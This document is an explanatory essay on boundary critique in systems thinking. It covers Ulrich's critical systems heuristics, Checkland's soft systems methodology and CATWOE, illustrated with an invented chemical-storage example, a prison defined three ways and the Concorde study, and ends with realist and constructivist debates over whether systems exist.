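# Boundary critique: how system boundaries are drawn, questioned and contested, with application to AI safety cases

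## What a boundary judgment is and where the idea came from

Boundary critique is the practice of exposing and debating the judgments that settle what belongs to a system, whose interests count and which facts are relevant. It comes from systems thinking, a loose family of approaches in management science and planning that study a problem together with its surroundings. The people who developed it worked on public policy, company management and rural development, among other things. Boundary judgments are involved whenever somebody claims that a change is an improvement or that a thing is safe, because any such claim takes some things into account and leaves out the rest. Engineers make these judgments when they vouch for a chemical plant, and so do AI developers when they argue that a model is safe to release.

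### The store and the lorries

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that a company keeps a large stock of a toxic chemical on one site. An analyst estimates the expected deaths from a leak or a fire at 0.04 a year. The company then cuts the stock on site and keeps most of the chemical in lorries, which deliver small loads as the plant needs them. Expected deaths fall to 0.01 a year on site but rise from zero to 0.05 a year on the road.

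| Expected deaths a year (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| On the road | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| Together | 0.04 | 0.06 | +0.02 |

The change prevents 0.03 deaths a year inside the site fence, and the site manager can truthfully say so. If the analyst also counts deaths on the road, the change causes a net increase of 0.02 deaths a year. Both calculations are correct. They differ because they cover different areas, and the analyst can't work out which area to use by studying the site figures more carefully.

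Werner Ulrich, a social scientist and philosopher who taught in Switzerland, calls a decision of this kind a boundary judgment in his 2005 primer, *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*. Most of the vocabulary here is his. A boundary judgment is a decision, stated or tacit, about which facts, values and people count as relevant to a claim. The fence is the most visible one in the example, but the analyst also decided to count deaths and ignore injuries, and to compare the lorries with the old stock rather than with a less toxic chemical, which the company could perhaps have switched to. In *Critically Systemic Discourse* (2001), Ulrich explains that he says "boundary judgments" where others say "boundaries" because the choice rests on assumptions that anyone can question.

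The boundary judgments behind a claim together make up its reference system, and the claim has a definite meaning only relative to that system. "The change makes things safer" is true in the manager's reference system and false in that of a family living on the lorry route. If the manager and the family argue without noticing this, they are, as Ulrich puts it, speaking about different subjects. He uses the term sub-optimisation for what happens when people define improvement over less than the whole relevant system, so that the store gets better while the arrangement as a whole gets worse.

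Every claim is also partial in both of the ordinary senses Ulrich intends: it covers only part of the situation, and it serves some parties better than others. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, connect the two senses by arguing that a selective picture does harm once somebody acts on it. The site figure is merely incomplete until the company relies on it in deciding to move the stock, and then the omission harms particular people. Adding the road does not remove the partiality, because the larger count still leaves out injuries, spills into rivers and the diesel that the lorries burn.

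The manager, the analyst and the inspector who approves the change are the involved, who take part in the decision. The motorist behind the lorry and the family at the bad bend are the affected, who bear the consequences without taking part. Ulrich also counts among the affected those who cannot speak for themselves, such as future generations and non-human nature. The line between the two groups can move, since a lorry driver with a seat on the company's safety committee both faces the risk and has a say in it. But the people who draw a boundary usually have the least reason to notice what lies outside it. In the invented case, the saving goes to people at the site, some of whom had a say, and the new risk falls on people who had none.

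### Facts, values and boundaries

Ulrich draws facts, values and boundary judgments as the corners of a triangle and argues that changing any one of them changes the other two.

Once the boundary extends beyond the fence to include the road, the accident rate of chemical lorries and the number of houses along the route become relevant facts. The wider boundary also raises the value question of whether a bystander's death should weigh the same as the death of a worker who knew the risk and was paid to take it.

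A change of values has a similar effect. If the company decides that who carries the risk matters as well as how many people die, a single total is no longer enough. The analyst needs a figure for each group, and the boundary has to include everyone who bears a share of the risk. New facts can also prompt a change. If someone learns that the drivers park overnight in a lay-by beside a block of flats, the residents belong inside the boundary, and a measure of success that covers only moving lorries has to be revised. In an everyday example from Ulrich and Reynolds, knowing something about how burning fuel affects the climate may be enough to change what a person means by an "improvement" in traffic policy.

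Ulrich calls going round the corners in this way systemic triangulation. It is useful for finding out what a disagreement is about. For example, two people may argue over accident statistics when their actual dispute is over whether a haulier's accidents are the company's concern. The process may never end, since each new fact may move the boundary and each new boundary brings in more facts.

A boundary can fail in two ways. If the analyst meant to count every death that the change would cause but did not think of the parked lorries, she missed a causal path. Her figure is wrong by her own standard, and evidence will correct it. If she knows the road figure but leaves it out because she thinks road accidents are the haulier's responsibility, accident records cannot show that she is wrong. Anyone who disagrees has to argue that the company must answer for a death at the bend.

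A complete count does not settle the question of value either. If the invented figure for deaths added by the road were only 0.02 a year, the road would lower the total from 0.04 to 0.03, and an analyst who counts every death equally would approve it. But the family at the bend would still bear a new risk that nobody asked them about.

Ulrich treats both failures as boundary judgments. In his view, people who agree that something is relevant but fail to consider it properly, for lack of information or through an error, have in effect excluded it. This stretches the word "judgment", since nobody in such a case judged anything. The justification is presumably that the outcome is the same for whoever got left out, which seems a good reason to look for both failures but doesn't justify handling them alike. A critic who confuses them will offer statistics in a dispute about duty, or morally reproach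 someone who made an honest mistake and would gladly fix it. Ulrich does distinguish three ways an assumption can stay hidden: its holders may not see it, may take it for granted, or may see it clearly and have no interest in disclosing it. Any of these could explain the same reassuring figure of 0.01.

Some questions are hard to classify as either factual or value questions. Whether the new storage plan "causes" a crash in which the lorry driver was looking at his phone is partly a question about how crashes happen and partly one about blame. Ulrich also points out that a sentence can sound purely factual and still contain a value judgment. For example, "Road accidents are not relevant here" is a claim about which facts ought to count.

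Ulrich holds that no boundary is objectively right, but a boundary can still be wrong for a particular claim. The fence fits the manager's claim if he says that the *site* is safer, but not if he says that the *public* is safer. A critic can show this without first agreeing with him about values.

### From systems engineering to boundary critique

The idea developed in reaction to methods that left little room for such questions. Checkland (2000), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, groups together systems engineering, the systems analysis of the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and classic operations research, the mathematical study of how to run operations well. In all of them, a "system" was a thing in the world that an engineer could improve. The engineer stated its objective, such as making a product of a certain quality at a certain rate within a budget, and then designed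 the means. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers took both the objective and the boundary as given.

C. West Churchman (1913–2004) had worked in this tradition himself. According to the University of California's *In Memoriam C. West Churchman*, he was a philosopher who took charge of methods for testing small-arms ammunition during the Second World War. In 1957 he joined the Berkeley faculty and published the first textbook of operations research with Russell Ackoff and Leonard Arnoff. His later books dealt with ethics and with how a model's recommendations affect people. Midgley (2015), in *Systemic Intervention*, describes his basic insight as the link between boundaries and values. Values guide where the boundary is drawn, and the boundary determines who and what is included. Unlike the engineers, Churchman thought analysts should not accept the boundary as given. He wanted them to extend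 it as far as they could while keeping the problem manageable, a process he called sweeping in.

Peter Checkland's doubts came from practical failure. In the 1960s his department at Lancaster University set out to apply systems engineering to real organisations. It found that people often had trouble saying what the system was or what its objectives were, and that this was usually the cause of their problem. When a director of the British Aircraft Corporation asked for help with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, Checkland and a colleague modelled "a system to carry out the project" and assumed without question that it was an engineering project. He later thought it just as defensible to treat Concorde as a political project, because the French president had made it a test of Britain's sincerity in applying to join the European Common Market. Soft systems methodology grew out of such experiences.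 It compares several root definitions, which are short statements of what a notional system does and from whose outlook. Checkland and the engineers disagree about whether the word "system" names a thing in the world or a way of organising an inquiry into it.

Ulrich studied under Churchman at Berkeley and calls him his mentor in *A Tribute to C. West Churchman* (2002). His main book, *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983), set out critical systems heuristics, a framework of twelve questions for bringing boundary judgments into the open. He kept Churchman's link between boundaries and values but dropped his remedy, which was to keep enlarging the boundary, as when an analyst adds the road, then the river, then the diesel. Claiming to take in the whole relevant system, Ulrich wrote in 2001, is "reserved to heroes and gods". He thinks the planner's main duty is instead to disclose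 the boundary alongside the result and expose it to challenge. Ulrich also disagrees with Checkland, whose soft systems methodology compares its models with a "problem situation". Ulrich and Reynolds object that people's perception of that situation already depends on boundary judgments and needs the same scrutiny.

Ulrich's position is the more practical one, since no analyst can include everything. But a company can openly disclose that its analysis stops at the fence and keep sending out the lorries. Ulrich answers that disclosure only prepares a decision, which democratic institutions should then make. Much therefore depends on whether such institutions exist and whether the people affected can reach them.

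Gerald Midgley, of the University of Hull, has studied since 1992 what happens when disclosing boundary judgments does not end the argument. He credits Ulrich with coining the term "boundary critique" in 1996, but uses it more broadly for all work on boundaries from Churchman onwards. On Midgley's reading, Ulrich accepts a boundary judgment as truly rational only if everyone involved and affected has agreed to it in dialogue. In his own primer, Ulrich requires less. He welcomes agreement, but says the parties gain something even if they only come to understand how their reference systems differ. Midgley differs from Ulrich mainly in starting with groups already in conflict over a narrower and a wider boundary. He studies how the people and issues between the two boundaries become marginal.

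### The stated context of a safety case

To vouch for a system, engineers in some industries write a safety case, which sets out their reasoning and evidence for calling it safe enough in a stated context. The context specifies what the system is, what people will use it for, where, and under what conditions.

Suppose the chemical company writes a safety case for its reduced stock and gives the context as "storage and handling within the site fence". It offers tank inspections, tests of the leak detectors and the figure of 0.01 deaths a year. Every step of the argument may hold, and an inspector who checks only the steps will pass it. The argument omits the 0.05 deaths on the road because they fall outside the stated context.

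Ulrich holds that boundary judgments fix the range within which an argument validly applies. A safety case's statement of context does this in writing, so it is a boundary judgment in the full sense. It also does part of what Ulrich asks of everybody. In *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, answering a reader in 2022, he described the core of his approach as an effort to face the contextual nature of one's views and "to limit one's claims accordingly". A company limits its claim in this way when it writes that its safety argument applies "within the site fence".

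But the phrase only shows where the boundary is and doesn't explain why it is there. People also tend to drop the limit when they use the case, as when a director cites it to a newspaper as proof that the company handles the chemical safely. Ulrich advises asking about the effective reference system, the conditions under which the claim really holds, whatever its makers intended. For the store, that means asking where the rest of the stock went and whether the company has given anyone a reason for leaving it out of the case.

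## Writing rival definitions of the same system

In soft systems methodology (SSM), people set a boundary by saying what an activity is for. A manager who defines the chemical store as "a system to keep the stock safe on site" leaves out the lorries, while "a system to get the chemical to the plant without hurting anyone" includes them. Practitioners write several such definitions of one situation, each from a different outlook, and use them to question what people are actually doing. Checkland started from engineering, but *Introduction to SSM 2023* (2023) describes the current approach as a way for a group to learn about any complex situation, rather than to design a particular working system.

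### The learning cycle

In their 2010 account of SSM, Checkland and the consultant John Poulter describe a cycle of four activities. People find out about a situation that somebody thinks needs attention, build models of activities that might be relevant to it, use the models to question the situation, and decide what to change. In practice they go back and forth between these activities, because discussing one model usually raises new questions about the situation or suggests another model worth building.

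Finding out often starts with a "rich picture", a drawing of the people in the situation, their relationships and their complaints. Checkland and Poulter draw one for a headteacher who has to decide whether to take school meals away from the county's caterers. The picture includes parents who want healthier food at no extra cost, pupils who like burgers and chips, and a chairman of governors who runs a catering company. The practitioner shows the picture to the people in it and asks what is wrong or missing. Checkland admits that even an elaborate picture is selective, and people left out of it, such as a kitchen worker, won't be asked what is missing.

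Checkland adds three analyses to the picture. In Analysis One, the practitioner works out who asked for the study, who is carrying it out, and who might "own" the issue, meaning anyone who could be concerned or affected. Owners needn't know they have an issue. When Checkland's team helped a community centre in a run-down part of Liverpool, it counted the city's social services department as a possible owner, although nobody in the department had yet seen a problem. A manager from the RAND Corporation took the much narrower view that the analyst serves a decision-taker who legitimately holds power. Checkland and Poulter object that this makes the client the only owner and leaves out everyone else's outlook. Under their broader approach, the practitioner still decides who counts as a possible owner.

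Analysis Two covers the social setting: the roles people hold (including informal ones, such as the person who can get away with saying anything), how others expect them to behave, and the standards used to judge that behaviour. Analysis Three covers politics. The practitioner asks what gives a person power there, which may be rank, access to information or the job of writing the minutes. In one consultancy firm, a manager tried to win an argument by reminding his colleague that he was "NKT", one of those who never knew Tom, the firm's late founder. The practitioners concluded that only changes supported by people who had known Tom were likely to happen.

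A model in SSM is a set of perhaps five to nine linked activities that would together achieve some purpose, plus a few for monitoring the result and correcting course. The practitioner derives it from one declared worldview and leaves out whatever that worldview doesn't require. Checkland does not offer the model as a description of anything real, but people can find it hard to avoid describing what they know. The distribution manager of a manufacturing company kept drawing the way his own department worked. Such a model is no use for questioning the department, because the department would only be compared with itself.

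Checkland's team made a similar mistake early on by giving its models the same boundaries as the client's departments, so a company with a production department got a model of a production system. In a petrochemical company, the team tried modelling "a system to innovate" instead. Some of the activities in that model were happening in research, some in production, some in marketing and some nowhere. Checkland thinks the model was useful because its boundary cut across the departments. He warns against using only models that follow the organisation chart.

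To question the situation, the group asks of each activity in a model whether anyone does it, who does it and how, and who else could. It looks for changes that are both "arguably desirable", given the models, and "culturally feasible" for these people with their history and politics. It also needs an accommodation, a version of the situation that people with conflicting worldviews can live with. Checkland and Poulter complain that much of the literature confuses this with consensus, which they think is rare and mostly confined to trivial matters. Their example is the British coal strikes of the 1970s. The miners were in dispute with the Coal Board over pay, yet members of their union went down every mine every day to run the pumps that kept it from flooding and being lost. Both sides held to their positions on pay but were unwilling to destroy the industry over it.

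An accommodation can also be modest. In a large publishing and printing company, the publishers and the printers quarrelled over issues such as whether to print a magazine in-house. Merging the two operations was out of the question, but after discussing the models they settled on a new unit staffed part-time from both sides, and the board approved it. Checkland and Poulter's account ends with the chief executive hoping that the unit would improve relations, so the case is evidence that the discussion led to a decision, but not that relations improved.

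### What goes into a definition

Each model starts from a root definition, which centres on a transformation, meaning a change the system makes to something it takes in. Checkland recommends the form "do P by Q in order to contribute to achieving R", which covers what the system does, how and why. In Checkland and Poulter's stock example, a householder paints the garden fence (P) by hand (Q) to improve the look of the property (R). Even here, someone has to decide who judges the look. It could be the householder, a partner, a future buyer or the neighbours, who may dislike the colour.

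Including Q, the method, also narrows the choice of means. Drexel University's *Root Definitions*, a set of teaching notes by Susan Gasson, advises leaving it out. If a council defines its purpose as "charge more for driving than for public transport", nobody will think of other ways to make driving less attractive. Checkland wants Q included so that the writer must defend it as a plausible way of doing P. Both positions are reasonable, and a writer could presumably start without Q and then write several definitions that differ only in their Q.

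The CATWOE checklist covers customers, actors, transformation, worldview, owner and environmental constraints. Each entry involves a boundary choice that is easy to miss.

"Customers" are the people the activity directly affects, whether as beneficiaries or as victims. The everyday meaning of the word tends to hide the victims. Vanguard's *Peter Checkland*, a page on a consultancy's website, defines customers as "the beneficiaries of the system". Gasson's notes mention victims, but her worked examples leave them out. She defines one parking problem in two ways. In the first, traffic wardens act on behalf of pedestrians by penalising parking that endangers them. In the second, officials act on behalf of environmental lobbyists by making driving less attractive than public transport. Drivers pay under both, yet neither lists them as customers. The worldview in the first is that drivers ignore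 pedestrians' safety unless they fear punishment. Both definitions list drivers under "environment" as a powerful lobby that gets in the way, and the second adds that charges alone would affect poor drivers but not wealthy ones.

Writers also disagree about how far to follow a system's effects. Checkland held in 1979 that people often name customers "at several removes". For example, they list shoppers as the customers of a production planning system, when its direct customers are the people on the production line. Bergvall-Kåreborn, Mirijamdotter and Basden (2003), in *Reflections on CATWOE, a Soft Systems Methodology Technique for Systems Design*, reply that indirect effects often decide whether a system succeeds. They cite a ticketing system at the French railways that affected ticket-office staff, trade unions and the travelling public as well as the passengers who bought tickets. Naming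 only direct customers, as Checkland advised, keeps a definition short, but it would make it easy to leave out the family on the lorry route.

"Actors" are the people who carry out the activity, and naming them settles whose skills and working conditions the group will discuss. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues found that published studies seldom vary this entry. To define the "transformation", the group chooses the one thing the system changes, and everything else becomes a resource or a side effect. Checkland's favourite example of a mistake here is a definition that turns "need for food" into "food", which is impossible. The "worldview" is whatever makes the transformation seem worth doing. An empty worldview, such as the belief that organised health care is feasible and desirable (paraphrased from Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues), gives nobody anything to disagree with.

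The "owner" is whoever could stop the activity. Checkland places the owner in the wider system that contains this one, which usually means someone with formal authority. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues think that's too narrow, since a famous chef who walks out could close a restaurant just as surely as its legal owner could. A group that names only the legal owner will not ask what the chef wants.

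Finally, the "environment" is whatever the system takes as given. Listing something here removes it from the discussion, so Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues separate constraints that nature imposes, such as gravity, from those that people made and could change, such as an organisation's structure. They also point out that systems thinkers usually define the environment as the things that affect a system and that it can't control, which leaves out people whom the system affects but who have no power over it. In CATWOE these people can only appear as customers, and only if somebody remembers to include victims, whereas Ulrich's twelve questions ask about them directly.

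### How CATWOE came about

Checkland and D. S. Smyth published the checklist in 1976. According to Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues, it came partly from intuition and partly from experience and the systems theory of the day. Smyth and Checkland then tested the hypothesis that all six elements would be traceable in a well-formed root definition. They looked for missing elements in a range of definitions and compared each definition with what had happened, to see whether the omissions had mattered. They also checked the elements against a general model of what any system must contain. Checkland reported in 1981 that the analysis had suffered whenever an element was missing.

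That evidence isn't strong, though it is more than most management checklists have. The people who proposed the elements also judged whether leaving one out had done harm, and they did so after they knew how things had turned out. Checkland argued in 1972 that nobody can show a methodology works, because a rough-and-ready approach might have done better, and the same argument applies to his checklist.

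Practice has become less strict since then. The Institute for Systems Engineering's guide (IfSE, 2025) requires only the transformation and the worldview, and its own example, about controlling contact between people inside and outside a prison, omits the actors. Checkland increasingly preferred the P, Q, R form, which doesn't mention people. Bergvall-Kåreborn and colleagues point out that if the early finding still holds, these omissions probably harm the analysis. Basden and Wood-Harper (2006) try to repair the checklist in *A philosophical discussion of the root definition in soft systems thinking*, reworking each element using the ideas of the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd, who distinguished many aspects of reality.

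### A prison defined three ways

Checkland and Poulter illustrate conflicting worldviews with prisons, which one person sees as punishment and another as rehabilitation. A third common view is that prisons protect the public. The entries below are invented but follow Checkland's pattern, including his three standard measures of performance. Efficacy is whether the transformation happens, efficiency is whether it uses as few resources as possible, and effectiveness is whether it serves the larger aim. A pill that cures a headache is efficacious, but it is inefficient if it costs too much and ineffective if the headache was a sign of something worse.

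| | Punishment | Rehabilitation | Protection of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root definition | Carry out the court's sentence, by holding the offender for the full term, in order to do justice | Prepare offenders for a lawful life, by teaching and treating them in custody, in order to reduce reoffending | Keep dangerous people away from the public, by confining them securely, in order to prevent serious crime |
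| Customers | Beneficiaries: victims of the crime. Victims: prisoners and their families | Beneficiaries: prisoners and their future neighbours. Victims: prisoners pushed into treatment they do not want | Beneficiaries: people outside. Victims: prisoners who would never have offended again |
| Actors | Prison officers | Teachers, therapists, officers | Security staff, risk assessors |
| Transformation | Unserved sentence → served sentence | Person likely to reoffend → same person, ready for a lawful life | Dangerous person at large → same person in custody |
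| Worldview | Offenders deserve to lose their liberty in proportion to what they did | People can change, and help makes it more likely | Some people will hurt others unless somebody locks them up |
| Owner | The legislature, which could choose other penalties | The ministry that pays, and prisoners, who could refuse to take part | The ministry, and courts that could order release |
| Environment | Sentence lengths, legal standards of treatment | Sentence lengths, jobs and housing outside | Sentence lengths, unreliable predictions of risk |
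| Efficacy | Prisoners serve the full term | Prisoners leave with the intended skills | Nobody escapes |
| Efficiency | Cost per day served | Cost per person who completes the programme | Cost per secure place |
| Effectiveness | Crime victims and the public think justice has been done | Former prisoners stay out of trouble for years | Fewer people outside suffer serious crime |

Suppose a man serves his full prison term without incident and leaves with no job and nowhere to live. The prison has done well on the efficacy measures for punishment and protection, and badly on the one for rehabilitation. The officials in charge of each purpose could report accurately on him and still disagree about whether the prison works.

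The rehabilitation definition also extends well beyond the prison. A model built from it would include finding out why each person offended, agreeing a plan, teaching, treating, keeping up contact with the family, arranging work and housing, and checking how the person is doing a year later. A group that asks who does each of these may find that nobody is responsible for the last, because the prison's responsibility ends at release. The model of innovation in the petrochemical company works in the same way.

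All three definitions take sentence lengths as given, so none would help someone who thinks the sentences are the problem. That person needs a definition one level up, such as "a system to respond to crime", in which prison is only one of the means. The definitions also share a gap: if one prisoner beats up another in a cell, none of the nine measures directly records a failure. A prisoner might have offered a fourth definition, perhaps "a system for getting through the sentence unharmed", which would have made the gap obvious. Several definitions can still give a narrow view if people in similar positions write them all.

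An accommodation here might be day release to a job during the last months of a sentence. Nobody would have to change their mind about what a prison is for. People who want punishment could accept it because the sentence is no shorter, and those worried about safety could accept it if officials assess each prisoner first. The teachers would get roughly what they wanted.

### What the Concorde team left out

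In his 2000 retrospective, Checkland uses the Concorde study to show what happens when people write only one definition. His team had settled on "a system to carry out the project" and had made two choices in doing so without noticing.

The team had to choose which activity to model. It could have chosen "a system to manage relations with the British Government", since the government was paying, or "a system to sustain a European precision engineering industry", since Concorde would stimulate that kind of work. The team also had to choose a worldview, and could have treated Concorde as a political project. On the day the Concorde agreement was signed, the British government made it known that it expected to join the European Community within a year. A few weeks later, President de Gaulle told a press conference that the negotiations over British membership might well fail.

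The engineering definition therefore mainly left out the reason for the project. It states what the system does (P) but not why (R). In CATWOE terms, it puts the two governments in the environment, as a source of money and constraints, whereas a political definition would probably name them as owners, since they could have stopped the project. A manager using the engineering definition would look for ways to build the aircraft faster or more cheaply, while one using the political definition might ask which delays the governments would tolerate and why. Checkland says only that a political model might have been as useful as the technical one, or more so. The team didn't build one, so the two can't be compared.

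### Whether the debate favours those in charge

Michael Jackson, a British management scientist, made the best-known objection to this approach. In *The nature of soft systems thinking*, Jackson (1982) criticised Churchman, Ackoff and Checkland for relying on open debate to decide what counts as an improvement. An employee who argues with a director may be risking a job, and the director has better information and more practice at meetings. A debate on those terms will tend to confirm the existing arrangement while looking like agreement. John Mingers, another critic, complained that Checkland treats conflicts as differences of outlook when some of them come from the way society distributes power and wealth. On this view, SSM is conservative even when the definitions it produces are radical.

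Some of Checkland's own cases support the critics. In the consultancy firm, the practitioners expected only changes that the founder's old associates supported. In British hospitals in the early 1970s, Checkland and Poulter found, no change got through without the senior consultants. Checkland and Poulter advise practitioners to work out who could authorise action and involve those people as closely as possible. This is sensible advice for getting something done, but a practitioner who follows it may drop the options that powerful people dislike before anyone has discussed whether those people should have the power. The test of cultural feasibility makes this risk part of the method.

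In her notes on soft systems methodology (SSM), Gasson tells students that when two perspectives cannot be integrated, somebody has to decide which takes priority, and that "this is where your client's objectives come into play", though she wants the analyst to state explicitly who wins and who loses. She warns that her notes may subvert some of Checkland's intentions. On this point they do, because Checkland and Poulter say that the client's aims should never be the sole focus.

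Checkland replies to his critics by distinguishing a methodology, which is a set of principles, from a method, which is what a particular person does with those principles in a particular situation. He argues that a person may use SSM in a conservative or emancipatory way, but that critics who apply those labels to the principles confuse methodology with method. He has some evidence from the early 1980s, when a researcher named Atkinson examined three completed studies and found that the users had worked in very different ways. One was a consultant selling expertise, and another was committed to helping cooperatives become more effective.

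The cooperatives are a fair counterexample to the claim that SSM always serves management. They don't answer the narrower complaint about feasibility, because looking for feasible changes is a standard activity in Checkland's own account of the method. Distinguishing the principles from their use also makes the principles very hard to criticise, since any bad result can be blamed on the user. But then good results can't count in the principles' favour either, as Checkland more or less accepted in 1972.

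His better defence is probably practical. A proposal changes nothing unless someone with power accepts it, and Analysis Three at least gets the practitioner to look at who has power. Frank Stowell, who developed it, wanted people to be able to discuss power openly, which they usually avoid. But Checkland cautions that many organisations lack the confidence for such a discussion. In those organisations, the practitioner presumably keeps the analysis private.

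Jackson did not conclude that people should give up SSM. Dwivedi and Midgley, in *Festschrift for Mike Jackson*, describe how he moved from this critique to "methodological pluralism", which means drawing on both engineering-style and soft approaches. In the prison, that might mean having officers and teachers write rival definitions together, since they can argue on roughly equal terms, and finding another way to hear from prisoners, who depend on the officers for almost everything.

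## Whether a system is found in the world or made by the inquirer

One person can define a prison as "a system to carry out sentences" and another as "a system to reduce reoffending", so it isn't obvious that either phrase describes something that exists. Some systems thinkers hold that systems exist whether or not anyone studies them, while constructivists hold that an inquirer makes a system by deciding which things to connect. The dispute matters for boundary critique because it affects what could show that a boundary is wrong.

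### Checkland moves the word "system"

Checkland applies the word "system" to the process of finding out about the world, whereas engineers applied it to things in the world. He takes the world to be complex and mysterious, and thinks people can organise their inquiry into it as a learning system. On this view, a group that models a prison as "a system to reduce reoffending" should ask whether the model helps them discuss the prison, not whether it is true of the prison.

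His premise is that people can always interpret an activity as serving several purposes, so every model reflects somebody's choice among them. One of his examples is the European Common Agricultural Policy, which had three equally important objectives under the Treaty of Rome: to raise productivity, safeguard farm jobs and give consumers the best possible service. In his view, progress towards any one comes at the expense of the other two, so an engineer who asks for the system's objective gets no usable answer.

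This works well for purposeful human activities, but less well for a river, which floods regardless of what anyone thinks it is for. Checkland credits the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela with capturing what makes a living thing autonomous without relying on an observer's notions of purpose or function. They described it as a system whose elements generate the system itself. Checkland mentions them only to illustrate how systems ideas have developed, but the example suggests that some systems are more than ways of organising an inquiry.

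In his 1972 paper, Checkland still referred to "soft systems" as things in the world, and he first stated the present distinction explicitly in 1983. He accepts the common explanation that hard methods suit well-defined technical problems and soft ones suit messy human affairs, but says it doesn't define the difference between them. A soft systems thinker can treat a chemical plant as a system to engineer, as long as she remembers that she chose to see it that way.

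### Ulrich's map argument

In his 1981 diagram of soft systems methodology, Checkland drew a line between the everyday world, where the problem was, and the systems thinking about it. He later dropped the line because he thought it had served its purpose. Ulrich and Reynolds go further and deny that there is a sharp division between the two.

Ulrich and Reynolds argue that any description of a situation is a kind of map, because whoever describes it has already selected some aspects of an infinitely rich world. The philosopher Alfred Korzybski warned against confusing the map with the territory. Ulrich and Reynolds add that our perception of the territory is also a map, so people who compare a model with "the situation" are comparing two maps, probably shaped by the same selectivity. A site manager who leaves the road out of his model of the chemical store will probably leave it out when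 he describes the situation too, so comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

"Situation" and "system" differ only in degree of abstraction. People say "situation" for a description that stays close to ordinary perception, and "system" when they use systems concepts deliberately. Ulrich and Reynolds don't deny that there is a real world, but they argue that no method can reveal it securely and definitively, so nobody can claim to have the single right map. People can still argue over their maps, since the differences reveal what each mapmaker assumed. Ulrich says the choice of which boundary to act on is a question of legitimacy rather than validity.

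The premise seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Ulrich and Reynolds sometimes draw. A test can be selective as long as it doesn't rely on the assumption it is testing. The site manager leaves chemical lorries off his map because he thinks they are the haulier's business. Hospital staff who record road injuries also choose what to write down, but not on that basis, so their records can show that his map is incomplete. Ulrich and Reynolds could probably accept this, since they recommend using differences between maps. Their argument does rule out a group checking its model against its own impression of the situation and calling that an independent test.

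Churchman's position is less clear. According to Ulrich and Reynolds, he preferred to think of systems as real-world entities. But Midgley, in *Systems Thinking for Community Involvement in Policy Analysis*, credits him with rejecting the idea that a boundary is simply a real edge, like the skin of a body. For Churchman, a boundary might or might not coincide with a physical edge. The two accounts are compatible if Churchman thought that the whole system is real but that the analyst chooses how much of it to include. That would also explain his advice to keep sweeping more into the analysis, because each addition would bring the analyst closer to the real whole.

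### The critical realist objection

Critical realism, a philosophy associated with Roy Bhaskar, holds that the world exists independently of us and that our knowledge of it is always fallible. Mingers (2014), in *Systems Thinking, Critical Realism and Philosophy*, uses it to argue against Checkland. Mingers agrees that people experience the world only through their senses and language, and that nobody can prove that a system exists. But to infer from this that systems don't exist is to commit what Bhaskar called the epistemic fallacy, treating limits on what we can know as limits on what exists.

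Mingers proposes causal effect as the test of what exists. If researchers have to assume a structure to explain what they observe, they may provisionally take it to be real, even if nobody can perceive it. They then try to confirm or refute the explanation. In his view, early cyberneticians used negative feedback in this way, to explain how organisms could behave as if they had a purpose without any central control. Feedback loops couldn't explain anything if they were only a way of talking.

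In a private reply that Mingers prints, Checkland said he usually works with several models and worldviews, but it is occasionally fruitful to *choose* to see part of the world as a system. Mingers answers that this misses the point, because the explanation requires the system to be there. When a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching the boiler on and off, the feedback loop operates whether or not anyone chooses to see it.

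An observer still selects which system to study. In central heating, she may study the temperature control, the water flow or the gas supply, and each has a different boundary. But she can draw the boundary in the wrong place. If she wants to explain the steady temperature and leaves out the thermostat, her model will fail.

Some systems also make their own boundaries. A living cell produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, as cells did long before anyone studied them. For Mingers, the parts of a natural whole and the relations between them generate properties that belong to the whole and not to any part. He sees weaker forms of closure elsewhere, as in a gas pilot light that heats the sensor that keeps its gas flowing.

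The sociologist Niklas Luhmann made a similar claim about society, arguing that the law itself determines which communications count as legal and so draws its own boundary. Mingers is more cautious and calls the existence of social systems extremely contentious. That doubt limits the argument's use in boundary critique, which mostly deals with companies, public programmes and the people they affect. Even if courts decide what counts as a legal question, someone can still object that they decide it badly.

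Mingers also thinks that some descriptions are more accurate than others. He borrows an example from Bhaskar, who pointed out that "depopulation", "people dying" and "people being murdered" are all true of the Nazi genocide, but the last is the most accurate. The example is persuasive, partly because hardly anyone disputes that the killings were murder. Mingers accepts that the word "terrorist" depends much more on the speaker's perspective. Arguments over boundaries are often closer to that case.

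### Midgley puts the boundary first

Constructivists and realists both start by separating the observer from the world, and Midgley objects to this. In his 2000 book he argues that the sharp separation has kept ethical questions out of science and encouraged scientists to study isolated causes and miss side effects, such as the extra risks he says drivers took once seat belts became compulsory. He reviews four systems thinkers who tried to overcome the separation, including Maturana, and finds a subtler version of it in all of them. He thinks it doesn't help to treat language as the source of both observer and observed, because that only adds a third thing to relate to the other two.

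Midgley proposes starting with the act of drawing a boundary. People make one judgment about what is being studied and another about the knowing system that studies it, which might be an engineer, a company or a whole village. In a passage that Mingers quotes, Midgley says that subjects then "come to be defined in exactly the same way as objects". *Knowing Differently in Systemic Intervention* likewise describes a single process of judgment that identifies both. Midgley requires only that the knowing system include sentient beings. He thinks realists and constructivists can both describe their positions in these terms, provided neither insists on a single correct boundary.

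Part of Midgley's case is that observers shape what they see. *Systems thinking, complexity and the philosophy of science* cites a 1957 experiment in which Bagby showed people from the United States and Mexico two landscapes at once, one to each eye. Almost all of them saw only the landscape from their own country. This is good evidence that background affects perception. But both landscapes were on display throughout, and Bagby could interpret the result only because he knew that.

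Mingers makes a similar objection to the whole proposal. He argues that drawing a boundary requires someone to draw it and a world to draw it on. He also worries about an infinite regress, because identifying the observer takes a judgment, and identifying who made that judgment takes another. Finally, he asks whether all boundaries are independent of any external world. If Midgley thinks they are, it is hard to see how he can change the world by intervening in it. Otherwise, he needs to explain how boundaries and the world are related.

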